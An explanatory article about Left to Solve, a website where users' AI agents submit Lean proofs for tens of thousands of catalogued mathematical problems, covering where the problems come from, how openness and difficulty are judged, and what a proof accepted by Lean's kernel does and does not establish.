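# Left to Solve, a French website where AI agents work on about 60,000 mathematical problems

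## What Left to Solve is and how it works

Left to Solve is a website that lists about 60,000 mathematical problems and invites anyone with an AI agent to try one. Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France, launched it on 26 November 2026. Visitors send their own agents, and the site runs no AI models itself. The agents write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a program checks those proofs step by step.

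The Russian daily Kommersant reported on 29 November, in *Во Франции запустили платформу Left to Solve для решения 60 тыс. задач* (2026), that the site held more than 60,000 problems and that almost 2,000 of them already had solutions verified in Lean. Most of the solved problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The site also lists the Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, so readers could wrongly assume that hundreds of problems of that difficulty had been solved. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) put the number of solved problems at 2,616 and cited experts who cautioned that people still need to examine the solutions.

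### Open problems, Lean and agents

An open problem is a mathematical question for which nobody knows a proof or a disproof. It isn't necessarily difficult. Specialists have tried and failed for generations to solve some open problems, but others are open because somebody wrote down a guess and nobody has spent much time on it since.

A known result, by contrast, is a theorem that already has a proof on paper. Left to Solve also lists many of these, because most known results still lack a proof in Lean. For example, two mathematicians proved Erdős Problem 999, better known as the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture, in a 57-page paper in 2019, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since submitted a Lean proof to the site. Turning such a paper into code can be hard work, even though the theorem is already known to be true.

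One of the two site sources that come up repeatedly is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue that the mathematician Neil Sloane began in the 1960s. Each entry has a number beginning with A and gives the first terms of a sequence, with formulas and references. Contributors often notice a pattern, test it on as many terms as they can compute, and record it as a conjecture when they have no proof. The encyclopedia contains thousands of these conjectures, many with no sign that anyone has tried to prove them.

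The Erdős problems come from a more prestigious source, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. He posed questions wherever he went and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public catalogue of the problems, and he and Adamczewski counted 652 as open in August 2026 in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Erdős asked easy questions as well as hard ones, so a problem is not necessarily deep just because he posed it.

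In Lean (the current version is Lean 4), a user writes both a mathematical claim and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Proofs on paper leave small steps for other mathematicians to fill in, but Lean allows no such gaps. *AI寫數學證明、電腦把關！認識數學驗證工具Lean* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, explains that AI systems now write proofs that need checking, and that Lean lets a computer check the logic.

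A complete example fits in a few lines. It proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The statement runs from `theorem` to `:=`, and the rest is the proof. In English, the statement is that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. "Even" here means that the number equals some number added to itself, so the proof's opening lines introduce r and s with a = r + r and b = s + s. The last line gives r + s as half of a + b and uses `omega`, an automatic routine for sums of this kind, to do the remaining arithmetic. If the last line gave r + s + 1 instead, Lean would report an error.

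Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one somebody intended, because that intention isn't in the file. When people write an open problem in Lean, they write only the statement and put the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go.

The line `import Mathlib` loads Mathlib, the large library of definitions and theorems that most work in Lean builds on. Without it, the example would have needed its own definition of even numbers, and a statement about prime numbers or integrals would have needed far more setup. Volunteers write Mathlib and other volunteers review each addition, so people have given its definitions a good deal of attention. A definition that an agent writes for a single problem gets no human review unless someone chooses to check it.

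An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer: it runs commands, writes files, reads the output and continues a task by itself. Lean suits agents well because, when a proof fails, it returns an error message within seconds or minutes that points to the faulty line. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent that only alternates between writing a proof and having Lean check it. The agent worked on the same sorts of problems as Left to Solve, Erdős problems and OEIS conjectures, half a year before the site opened.

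### From one pasted line to an accepted proof

A conjecture from the OEIS shows how the site works. Sequence A167481 involves the central binomial coefficients, the numbers 1, 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on that run down the middle of Pascal's triangle. These obey a recurrence, a rule that gives each term from the ones before it. If c(n) stands for the nth coefficient, counting from zero, then

(n + 1) · c(n + 1) = 2(2n + 1) · c(n),

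and with n = 2 this says 3 · 20 = 10 · 6. The terms of A167481 are more complicated: each is a sum with weights and alternating signs. In 2011 somebody conjectured that they too obey a certain recurrence. The conjecture then sat in the encyclopedia for fifteen years.

To set an agent on a problem like this, a user copies one line from the Left to Solve home page and pastes it into Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI (the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the code editor Cursor, or any other agent that can run commands. The line is an instruction to read and follow a file on the site. The user does not need to do anything else or know any mathematics. To choose a particular problem, the user can copy a line from that problem's page instead, and the agent then receives a brief with the site's information about it.

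On launch day the home page listed 59,396 entries, of which 55,471 were open problems written in ordinary mathematical prose that did not yet have a Lean statement. The checker needs a Lean statement to check a proof against, so agents could earn accepted proofs only on the other 3,925 entries. Slightly more than half of those were known results.

The site rates the difficulty of the problems from 1 to 100 and describes these ratings as estimates. P ≠ NP is rated 100. On launch day, the easiest open problems were rated 37, while a separate list of "quickest wins" started at 5 with items such as the claim that if P = NP, then every NP-complete language has a certain kind of optimal proof system. The site's own ratings therefore imply that the quickest wins were not open problems.

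An agent counts as live while it holds a problem and checks in every few minutes. Other people can still work on a problem that an agent has taken. In one launch-day snapshot, 75 agents were working on 71 problems, and two of the agents were on the same variant of Erdős Problem 291.

Users run the agents on their own computers, and the site only lists the problems and handles what the users send back (林, 2026, *開源平台 Left to Solve 靠分散式 AI 解出逾 2.5 萬道數學題*). The agent that worked on A167481 used Claude Opus 5.5 on a computer belonging to a group called Slash Digital Lab. The fullest account of what it did is in 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026), a report with an excited tone from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan. On 27 November, the day after the launch, the agent broke the complicated sum into two lemmas (smaller statements that serve a larger proof), applied a classical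 identity about binomial coefficients, and eliminated terms by algebra until it reached the recurrence. The proof took 37 lines of Lean.

The proof is very short, at thirty-seven lines, which suggests that the conjecture stayed open for fifteen years because nobody had worked on it seriously. This is a guess based only on the proof's length, and short proofs can be hard to find.

The agent then sends its file to the site, where the Lean checker compiles it in public. "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts," according to the home page. A file can compile and still prove nothing of interest, so the checker has to test for more than error messages, but for the user the proof is either accepted or rejected. If the checker accepts the proof, the site adds it to a public record of what agents have proved, the kind of each result and who gets the credit. The site also has a section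 of papers that present solutions for human readers.

An agent that makes no progress on a problem can hand it back. The site lists every such attempt, with the reason it failed, on a page called the graveyard. Human mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts, so others tend to repeat them. A later agent can in principle read the graveyard and try something else. How much that helps depends on the quality of the notes. Lean can check a proof but not a written remark that an approach "does not work", and an agent may have abandoned a good idea because it made a mistake in carrying it out.

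According to the home page on launch day, agents belonging to 119 people had taken 1,109 problems since midnight and submitted 520 proofs. The checker had accepted 357 of these, about two-thirds. More than half of the problems taken had no submission yet, but some agents were still working.

### How agents split a hard problem

Many theorems are too much for one agent to prove in one session, so the site also lets agents split a problem into parts. Agents did this with 46 hard problems on the first day. According to 新智元, one agent acts as chief architect and proves that the original conjecture follows from a few smaller statements. Other agents then work on those statements one by one. Once the checker has accepted a proof of each, the proofs together prove the original conjecture.

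A school-level example shows the logic. Suppose the target is that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The architect might propose two lemmas:

- 2 divides n³ − n for every n.
- 3 divides n³ − n for every n.

The architect has to prove that the target follows from these two lemmas, but it doesn't need to know how to prove either one. The target follows because 2 and 3 have no common factor. Two other agents can now work on the lemmas separately. Both will probably notice that n³ − n equals (n − 1) · n · (n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers, of which at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

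Strangers can collaborate this way because each lemma is written as a precise Lean statement. Their agents may run different models, and the people themselves may never have communicated. As long as each proof matches its statement, the proofs fit together, and no participant has to trust another's competence. Large collaborations between human mathematicians, by contrast, usually need a coordinator who understands the whole argument.

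The weak point is the split, because Lean can accept one that doesn't help solve the problem. Suppose the careless architect had asked for a proof that 9, rather than 3, divides n³ − n. Lean would accept this step, because 6 does divide n³ − n if both 2 and 9 do. But the lemma about 9 is false (for n = 2, n³ − n is 6), and other agents could work on it forever. A split can also go wrong less visibly, when one of the "smaller" statements is as hard to prove as the original. An accepted split therefore doesn't show how close the problem is to being solved.

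Automatic provers in general have this problem. Zhou (2026) explains in *Maestro* that most of them split a hard goal into lemmas, then split any lemma they fail to prove. A proof attempt may fail because the prover needs a hint, because the lemma is false, or because the plan that produced it was bad. A system that only records the failure cannot distinguish these cases and may keep dividing a bad plan until its budget runs out. Zhou adds a coordinator that has access to the whole proof, receives reports on why each attempt failed, and can correct a false lemma or scrap part of the plan. With the model Claude Opus 5, this system proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while the ordinary coding agent with the same model proved 19.

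Better management alone produced that large gain. The closest thing Left to Solve has to such a coordinator is the graveyard, which records why attempts failed but leaves the next agent to draw the conclusion. The site can sometimes direct its agents to a single problem, though. 新智元 reported that in the site's first days it was sending all idle agents to Erdős Problem 142, a number theory question with a $10,000 prize.

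### Who pays and who gets the credit

Users pay for running the models, which is the expensive part. Many used subscriptions they already had. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes people doing this over the Thanksgiving weekend. The site pays only for hosting and the checker, which largely explains how a student could start it between classes. Because the costs are spread over hundreds of private accounts, there is no single bill from which to calculate the cost per proof.

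The site is free to use, and supporters cover its share of the costs. Sponsors can put their logo on the home page for $50 or more. Left to Solve had one sponsor on launch day, the French site Diplomètre. AutoGPT, one of the earliest projects to build AI agents, announced its sponsorship within days.

On launch day, the home page advertised four million-dollar Clay prizes and $31,070 in Erdős prizes spread over 65 open problems. Left to Solve neither funds nor awards these prizes. Solvers have to claim the money from whoever offers it, under that sponsor's rules, and the site takes no cut.

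What the site hands out itself is credit. An accepted proof of an open problem earns the words "solved first by you", with the user's name from the code-sharing service GitHub and the agent and model that did the work. The name goes on the problem's page, on the user's profile and on a public leaderboard. The credit goes to the person who owns the agent, even if that person's whole contribution was to paste a line. The top of the leaderboard on launch day looked like this (Antigravity is another coding agent from Google):

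| Contributor | Agent and model | Points | Accepted proofs | Problems taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genbox | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,224 | 85 | 220 |
| Deldor14 | Codex, GPT-6 | 1,091 | 45 | 65 |
| TheWaler | Antigravity, Gemini 4 Neon | 818 | 28 | 43 |
| mattdorman | Antigravity, Gemini 4 Carbon | 270 | 12 | 19 |

Points evidently depend on more than the number of proofs. Genbox averages about 14 points per proof and TheWaler about 29, perhaps because harder problems earn more, though the home page gives no formula. The table is not a fair comparison of models, because the contributors chose different problems and Genbox took on five times as many as TheWaler. Baud's tally of the first 757 solved problems with a named model is not a fair comparison either. Claude was far ahead in it, but Claude Code is very popular with the sort of person who would join a site like this, so it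 had the most agents working on the problems.

According to the same home page, no open problems had been solved on the site. All the points in the table came from other proofs, mostly of known results.

The home page uses less restrained language about the credit, telling users to "Make history" and assuring them that, since Lean has checked the proof, "no one can take it away". Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist who has long argued that mechanical checking cannot replace human scrutiny, objected to this in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026). He thought the site was promising contributors a place in mathematical history based on a mechanical check, when people still had to judge what thousands of the accepted proofs had proved.

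### When "2,000 open problems solved" would be true

Most people who read that 2,000 open problems have been solved will think mathematicians now have 2,000 answers that nobody had in mid-November. They would be right only if four things are true.

1. The problems were open. Nobody had published a proof or a disproof before the agent sent in its own. A Lean proof of Erdős Problem 999 fails here however good it is, since the theorem dates from 2019.

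2. The proofs are valid. Each accepted file has to prove its Lean statement, with no trick or hidden assumption. 新智元 told its readers that a proof which compiles is 100% correct, and this is too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, explains that Lean code carries real information about whether a theorem is true, but that code written by an AI needs some tests first. In many recent cases, the post adds, nobody has yet run those tests systematically.

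3. The Lean statements are faithful, meaning that the code expresses the question the mathematician asked. When it does not, the result is a misformalization. A conjecture about all numbers greater than 1 may turn, through a small oversight, into a Lean statement about all numbers including 0. If 0 happens to break the pattern, an agent can disprove the statement at once, and the checker will rightly accept the disproof, while the conjecture itself stays as open as it was. DeMillo reported on 2 December that many accepted proofs on Left to Solve already carried a label to the effect that they answered the wrong question. He gave no figure for how many.

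4. The counter counts only cases that meet the other conditions. "Problems solved" can easily come to include known results, or fragments of a problem that agents have split. The difference can be very large: of the 25,004 problems with an accepted proof on 8 December, 林 put only 3,093 down as open problems with carefully checked statements.

A single failure removes a case from the list. Even a valid proof of a statement that matches the original problem adds no new answer if the theorem had already been published. A proof also leaves an open problem unsolved if the code states a different problem.

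No checker can determine whether an answer matters. A proof of P ≠ NP and a proof of the recurrence for A167481 would each add one to the counter.

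## Which of the listed problems are open

On launch day, Left to Solve advertised 57,410 open problems. Its catalogue broke down as follows.

| Kind of entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Open problems with a Lean statement | 1,939 |
| Open problems without a Lean statement | 55,471 |
| Known results with a Lean statement but no Lean proof | 1,986 |
| Total | 59,396 |

Only 3.4% of the open problems had a Lean statement, although the home page described its conjectures as "stated in Lean 4".

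Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reported that the home page listed 45,232 open problems on 2 December, 12,178 fewer than at launch. Accepted proofs probably explain only part of the drop, since the press had reported only 2,616 solved problems the day before. Baud may also have removed duplicates or problems that turned out to have known answers, but this is a guess.

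### Where the problems come from

Left to Solve takes its problems from about twenty sources, including the OEIS and the Erdős problems. Another is the Kourovka Notebook, in which group theorists have collected unsolved problems since 1965. The site also uses a list of 100 open problems by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green and questions that research mathematicians post on the website MathOverflow. Written on the Wall II supplies conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines), many of them generated by a computer program. Other problems come from Wikipedia, recent research papers, the Open Problem Garden and a list of open problems in quantum physics.

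Some of these sources are better evidence than others that a problem is open. Editors keep the Kourovka Notebook up to date, and Bloom does the same for the Erdős problems. But the site also has entries from Mathematics Stack Exchange, where people at every level ask for help. A question can go unanswered there because nobody who knows the answer has seen it.

Most of the Lean statements very probably come from a single place, Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes it, the collection has grown to 7,559 statements. Contributors label each one:

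- "Research open" (1,642 statements) is for open research-level problems. The instructions in Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the collection's page in Lean's package index, give the example that e + π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients.
- "Research solved" (2,923) is for known results, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Of these, 1,234 also have a computer-checked proof, which leaves 1,689 without one.
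- The other 2,994 are supporting statements: 2,144 tests, 608 basic facts about new definitions, and 242 textbook results. Their main use is to catch mistakes in the definitions.

The Erdős problems supply about half of the open statements.

| Source | Open | Solved | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 827 | 1,943 | 654 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 |
| OEIS | 190 | 155 | 1,455 |
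| Research papers | 133 | 224 | 243 |
| Green's list | 98 | 146 | 40 |
| Open quantum problems | 28 | 22 | 77 |
| Written on the Wall II | 9 | 54 | 108 |
| MathOverflow | 9 | 17 | 42 |
| Other | 62 | 85 | 59 |

Circumstantial but fairly strong evidence suggests that Left to Solve took its statements from this collection. The two use similar names, such as `erdos_291.variants.steinerberger_generalization` on the site and `erdos_1054.parts.iii` in the collection, and they share several unusual sources, including Written on the Wall II. Their sizes are also close. The site has 1,939 open problems in Lean and the collection has 1,642. For known results without a Lean proof, the site has 1,986 and the collection has 1,689. The difference is 297 in both cases, which looks like a coincidence. The site's extra statements must come from elsewhere or from a later version of the collection.

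If Baud did use Formal Conjectures, the collection's licence allowed it. The site would also have benefited, because people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection, although errors still get through. The 55,471 problems without a Lean statement can't have had this kind of review.

There are more statements than problems because contributors often write several statements for one problem. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 Erdős problems, of which 576 were resolved. That leaves 645 unresolved, but Formal Conjectures has 827 open Erdős statements, even though it doesn't cover every Erdős problem. An agent could therefore solve several open entries on the site but settle fewer problems.

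### When a problem counts as open

A statement is open on a given date if nobody has made public a proof or disproof of that exact statement by then. A proof on paper closes it, wherever the proof appeared and even if the list's maintainer has not seen it.

The word "exactly" matters because so many entries are variants of famous problems. Take Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that these grids exist for every size divisible by 4. They have found them for every such size up to 664, and 668 is the smallest size for which nobody knows. *Formal Conjectures* uses this as an example of how one conjecture produces several statements:

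- There is a Hadamard matrix for every size divisible by 4, up to 664 (solved).
- There is one of size 668 (open).
- There is one for every size divisible by 4 (open).

An agent that found a grid of size 668 would solve an open problem, but the conjecture would stay open. A proof that no such grid exists would refute the conjecture.

A variant listed under an open conjecture can also be an old theorem. One of the "quickest wins" on the launch-day home page was "One-Point Liouville Average", which the site filed under a conjecture of Chowla. The conjecture is about whether numbers with an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, are mixed in with the others as if at random. The one-point case is only that the two kinds are equally common in the long run, which follows from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896.

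Partly solved problems are very common. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by language models, marks 243 problems, nearly half the list, as "open" with some subcases solved. If an agent is reported to have solved "a case of" a famous conjecture, mathematicians may have solved that case long ago.

A conjecture that nobody has tried to prove is also open, though some organisations ask for more. A call for problems on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, part of a project by the research group Epoch AI, separately requires that a problem be open, hard and interesting. A problem is open if no solution is known. It is hard only if at least two professional mathematicians have tried to solve it, and interesting only if a solution would be worth publishing in at least a standard specialist journal.

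These distinctions are useful because the Left to Solve home page does not separate the first two. According to the page, every open problem on the site "has resisted mathematicians for years, often decades". That is true of P versus NP, but not of the many OEIS conjectures that nobody seems to have worked on.

Sometimes the answer exists but the list-keeper doesn't know about it. Erdős Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients c(n), which also appeared in the A167481 example. Can two products of these numbers be equal if no coefficient appears more than once? They can. For example,

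c(2) · c(6) · c(49) = c(3) · c(4) · c(50).

Erdős's question was whether there are only finitely many equalities of this kind. In fact there are infinitely many, because for every whole number a from 2 upwards, setting k = 8a² + 8a + 1 gives

c(a) · c(2a + 2) · c(k) = c(a + 1) · c(2a) · c(k + 1).

Anyone can check this with the recurrence for the central binomial coefficients, which reduces both sides to the same expression. The example above is the case a = 2. The question had already appeared in the 2012 selection tests for China's olympiad team. Professional mathematicians don't usually search olympiad papers for answers to Erdős's questions, which helps explain why they missed it.

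*Formal Conjectures* gives some idea of how often this happens. The maintainers froze 100 open statements as a benchmark and have since relabelled 17 as solved. Thirteen now have a computer-checked proof, and one followed from a new result on a related conjecture. For the other three, the answer was already in the literature.

In a sample of 100 problems, three had answers in the literature. If the same share holds for the site's 1,939 open problems in Lean, about 58 of them were not open at launch. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. The sample may also include answered problems that nobody has noticed. The share is probably higher among the prose entries, but nobody seems to have measured it.

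Erdős Problem 999, the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture, is easier to classify. It concerns how closely fractions approximate real numbers. Choose a tolerance ψ(q) ≥ 0 for every denominator q, and say that a fraction a/q in lowest terms is a good approximation to x if

|x − a/q| < ψ(q)/q.

Duffin and Schaeffer conjectured in 1941 that almost every x has infinitely many good approximations if the sum of φ(q)ψ(q)/q over all q is infinite, and only finitely many if the sum is finite. Here φ(q) is the number of numerators from 1 to q that share no factor with q other than 1.

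The finite half is easy, and Dimitris Koukoulopoulos and James Maynard proved the other half in their 2019 paper, so the problem is solved. A Lean proof is still useful for checking the long argument and for building later Lean proofs.

### The prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, but Left to Solve advertised only four Clay prizes at launch. The home page didn't name the four, but the number is consistent with the status of the seven problems at that time.

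| Problem | Question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a closed three-dimensional shape can shrink to a point, is the shape a three-dimensional sphere? | Known result: Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 and later declined the prize |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Do solutions of the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth? | Settled: OpenAI proved in September 2026 that they can break down |
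| Riemann hypothesis | Do the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, all lie on one line? | Known result since November 2026 |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does a theory central to particle physics exist as rigorous mathematics, and do its particles have a smallest positive mass? | Existence proved in November 2026, mass gap open |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check answers to a problem quickly, can it also find them quickly? | Open |
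| Hodge conjecture | Can certain features of shapes be built from pieces that equations describe? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does the behaviour of a certain function reveal whether an elliptic curve has infinitely many rational points? | Open |

The Navier–Stokes result shows why exact statements matter. Under the official rules, a solver can prove either that solutions always stay smooth or that they can break down, in unlimited space or in a space that repeats itself. OpenAI proved that solutions can break down in both kinds of space when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result on 8 September, and three days later Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement*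 (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Whether solutions can break down without an outside force is a separate question, and a catalogue would have to give it its own status.

The Yang–Mills problem is only partly solved. A committee of physicists reported that OpenAI's proof had passed their tests after they replaced a formal theorem that was slightly too weak (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The proof settles whether the theory exists, but the Clay problem also includes the mass gap. On 1 December, Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, still described the problem as a physics puzzle worth a million dollars.

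The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, six days before Left to Solve opened, so any article about the launch that called the hypothesis unsolved was out of date. According to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題*, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 21 November, but had moved Navier–Stokes to a category called "Active".

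An unawarded prize is poor evidence that a problem is open, because the award can come years after the solution. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, a committee decides only after a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted it. The Poincaré prize came more than seven years after Perelman began posting his proof. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defended the institute's unhurried process.

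Some of the site's hardest entries are broader than the corresponding Clay problems. One is the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a family of zeta functions and includes the original hypothesis as a special case. The site still listed it as open at launch, and a proof of the original doesn't settle it. Another is a strong form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture for number systems larger than the rational numbers.

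Most of the other advertised prizes are much smaller. The 65 Erdős prizes average about $480, and the largest is $10,000. The site counted 98 prize problems, compared with 69 prizes in its headline, perhaps because some prizes belong to problems with several variants.

Any list of open problems now goes out of date quickly. During 2026, mathematicians using AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. Lean proofs of statements already in Formal Conjectures confirmed that result and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. Left to Solve has a page for recently settled problems, including claims that still need verification. Keeping that page current is a huge job because the site has more than 57,000 problems. ProofAtlas follows only 500 problems, and its October edition had separately dated status notes for 148 of them.

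### The difficulty score

The home page gives no method for its difficulty scores, which are meant to help users choose a problem. Because there are nearly 60,000 entries, a language model or a formula probably produced most of the scores.

At least one score looks badly wrong. Erdős Problem 723 is about finite projective planes, which are systems of points and lines where any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The order of a plane is one less than the number of points on each line. Every known plane has an order that is a power of a prime, such as 7, 8 or 9, and the conjecture is that this is true of all finite projective planes.

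One of the open problems on the site is whether a projective plane of order 12 exists. This is the smallest order for which the answer is unknown. Clement Lam and colleagues needed an enormous computer search, finished in 1989, to rule out order 10. Many specialists know about the order 12 problem, and Left to Solve rated it 37, the same as the easiest open problems on the site.

The scale also stops at 100, so it can't show differences in difficulty among the hardest problems. The site gave 100 to both P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP, a related claim about whether short proofs exist for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. A proof of NP ≠ coNP would immediately prove P ≠ NP, so NP ≠ coNP can't be easier to prove, and it may be much harder.

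The score also covers both finding a proof of an open problem and writing a known proof in Lean, so a 50 for one doesn't necessarily mean the same as a 50 for the other.

OpenConjecture's creators, who collect conjectures from recent papers, warned on dlscience that readers should be sceptical when a language model judges how tractable a problem is. ProofAtlas ranks problems by importance rather than tractability, but its method is more informative because several models compare problems in pairs, and the expanded entries can include a range showing how uncertain a rank is.

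Left to Solve could test its scores by checking whether agents solve problems rated 40 more often than problems rated 60. The comparison would have to account for how many agents tried each problem, because users who trust the scores will send more agents to problems rated easier.

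## What a proof accepted by Lean establishes

Most users of Left to Solve have to rely on its proof checker, because Lean files are hard to read and can run to thousands of lines. But the proof of the A167481 conjecture is short enough to check by hand.

### The A167481 proof on paper

Write c(n) again for the nth central binomial coefficient, starting from c(0) = 1. OEIS's *A167481* defines the sequence by

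a(n) = c(n) − 2c(n − 1) + 4c(n − 2) − … + (−2)ⁿc(0),

which gives 1, 0, 6, 8, 54, 144, 636 and so on. On 16 November 2011 R. J. Mathar added the conjecture that

n·a(n) = 2(n − 1)·a(n − 1) + 4(2n − 1)·a(n − 2).

For n = 4, the left side is 4 · 54 = 216, and the right side is 6 · 8 + 28 · 6 = 48 + 168 = 216.

新智元 reported that the agent used two lemmas, a classical identity and some algebra, but didn't give the lemmas. A proof that fits this description needs only two facts:

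- a(n) = c(n) − 2a(n − 1). After c(n), every term in the sum for a(n) is −2 times a term in the sum for a(n − 1).
- n·c(n) = 2(2n − 1)·c(n − 1). This is the recurrence for the central binomial coefficients, with n in place of n + 1.

To combine them, multiply the equation for a(n) by n and move one term across:

n·a(n) + 2n·a(n − 1) = n·c(n) = 2(2n − 1)·c(n − 1).

The same equation, one step earlier in the sequence, gives c(n − 1) = a(n − 1) + 2a(n − 2). Substituting this on the right gives

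n·a(n) + 2n·a(n − 1) = 2(2n − 1)·a(n − 1) + 4(2n − 1)·a(n − 2),

and collecting the terms gives Mathar's recurrence. The agent may have divided the work differently, but the conjecture is certainly true.

It was also easy. The OEIS entry gives the generating function of the sequence, a formula whose power series has the terms a(n) as its coefficients:

A(x) = 1 / ((1 + 2x)√(1 − 4x)).

Differentiating it gives (1 + 2x)(1 − 4x)·A′(x) = 12x·A(x), and comparing the coefficients of xⁿ⁻¹ on both sides gives the recurrence again. The method is standard, so a specialist who tried the problem would probably have solved it in minutes.

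### From the file to the kernel

When Lean compiles a file, it first translates the statement into its internal language. This step, called elaboration, fills in details that people leave out, such as whether a "+" adds whole numbers or matrices.

Lean then builds the proof. In Lean's logic, a proof is an object called a proof term, and each statement determines what kind of object would prove it. For instance, a proof that a + b is even consists of a number and a proof that this number added to itself gives a + b. The last line of the earlier example, `exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩`, builds that pair. The number is r + s, and `omega` produces the proof that goes with it.

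People rarely write whole proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands like `omega` that construct terms automatically. Tactics are complicated programs and some have bugs, but the kernel checks every step of the finished term against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the term if any step breaks them. Someone who relies on an ordinary Lean proof therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the language model that wrote the file.

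Lean's kernel catches the kind of slip people miss on paper. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, according to Xena, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. One error is weak evidence, but the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

### Placeholders and axioms

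An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as an axiom too, one that can prove anything. A file with a `sorry` in it still compiles, with a warning, and this can hide a gap:

```lean
theorem helper : 1 + 1 = 3 := by
  sorry

theorem looks_fine : 1 + 1 = 3 := helper

#print axioms looks_fine
```

The kernel accepts `looks_fine` because it follows from `helper`. The last line makes Lean list every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Here Lean prints `sorryAx`, the internal name for `sorry`, which shows that the proof is incomplete.

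Placeholders have honest uses. When agents split a hard problem, for example, the architect can put a `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof.

A finished proof normally uses some or all of Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` is for treating different objects as the same. If someone builds fractions from pairs of whole numbers, for example, it makes the fractions from (1, 2) and (2, 4) equal.
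- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty, even when there is no rule for finding one. Together with the other two, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

Most mathematicians routinely accept all three axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that if the list contains any other axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

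Honest proofs commonly use one extra axiom, which comes from a method called native evaluation. The kernel calculates slowly, so Lean can instead compile a calculation into fast machine code and accept the answer. An agent that found a Hadamard matrix of size 668 might want to use this method, because checking all 222,778 pairs of rows means comparing about 149 million pairs of entries. But the proof would then depend on the kernel, Lean's whole compiler, and hand-written replacements for some of the library's functions. Lean records this added dependence as an axiom. The stricter checking tools can't check such proofs, so the agent might have to rewrite its proof even if the matrix is correct.

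### Four levels of checking

The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The statement means what it should; the authors of imported files were honest, checked their own theorems and used no unsound axioms |
| List of axioms | No placeholder or unusual axiom anywhere behind the theorem | The statement; the honesty of those authors |
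| lean4checker | The kernel checks the stored proofs again from scratch | The statement; nobody has tampered with the computer or changed how Lean interprets the statement |
| Comparator | The theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement | The trusted copy; Comparator and its sandbox; Lean's logic and kernel |

The check marks are enough for a mathematician's own work, where the likely problem is an honest mistake. lean4checker also catches some bugs in how Lean handles proofs before they reach the kernel, as well as simple attempts to get a theorem into the file without a proof.

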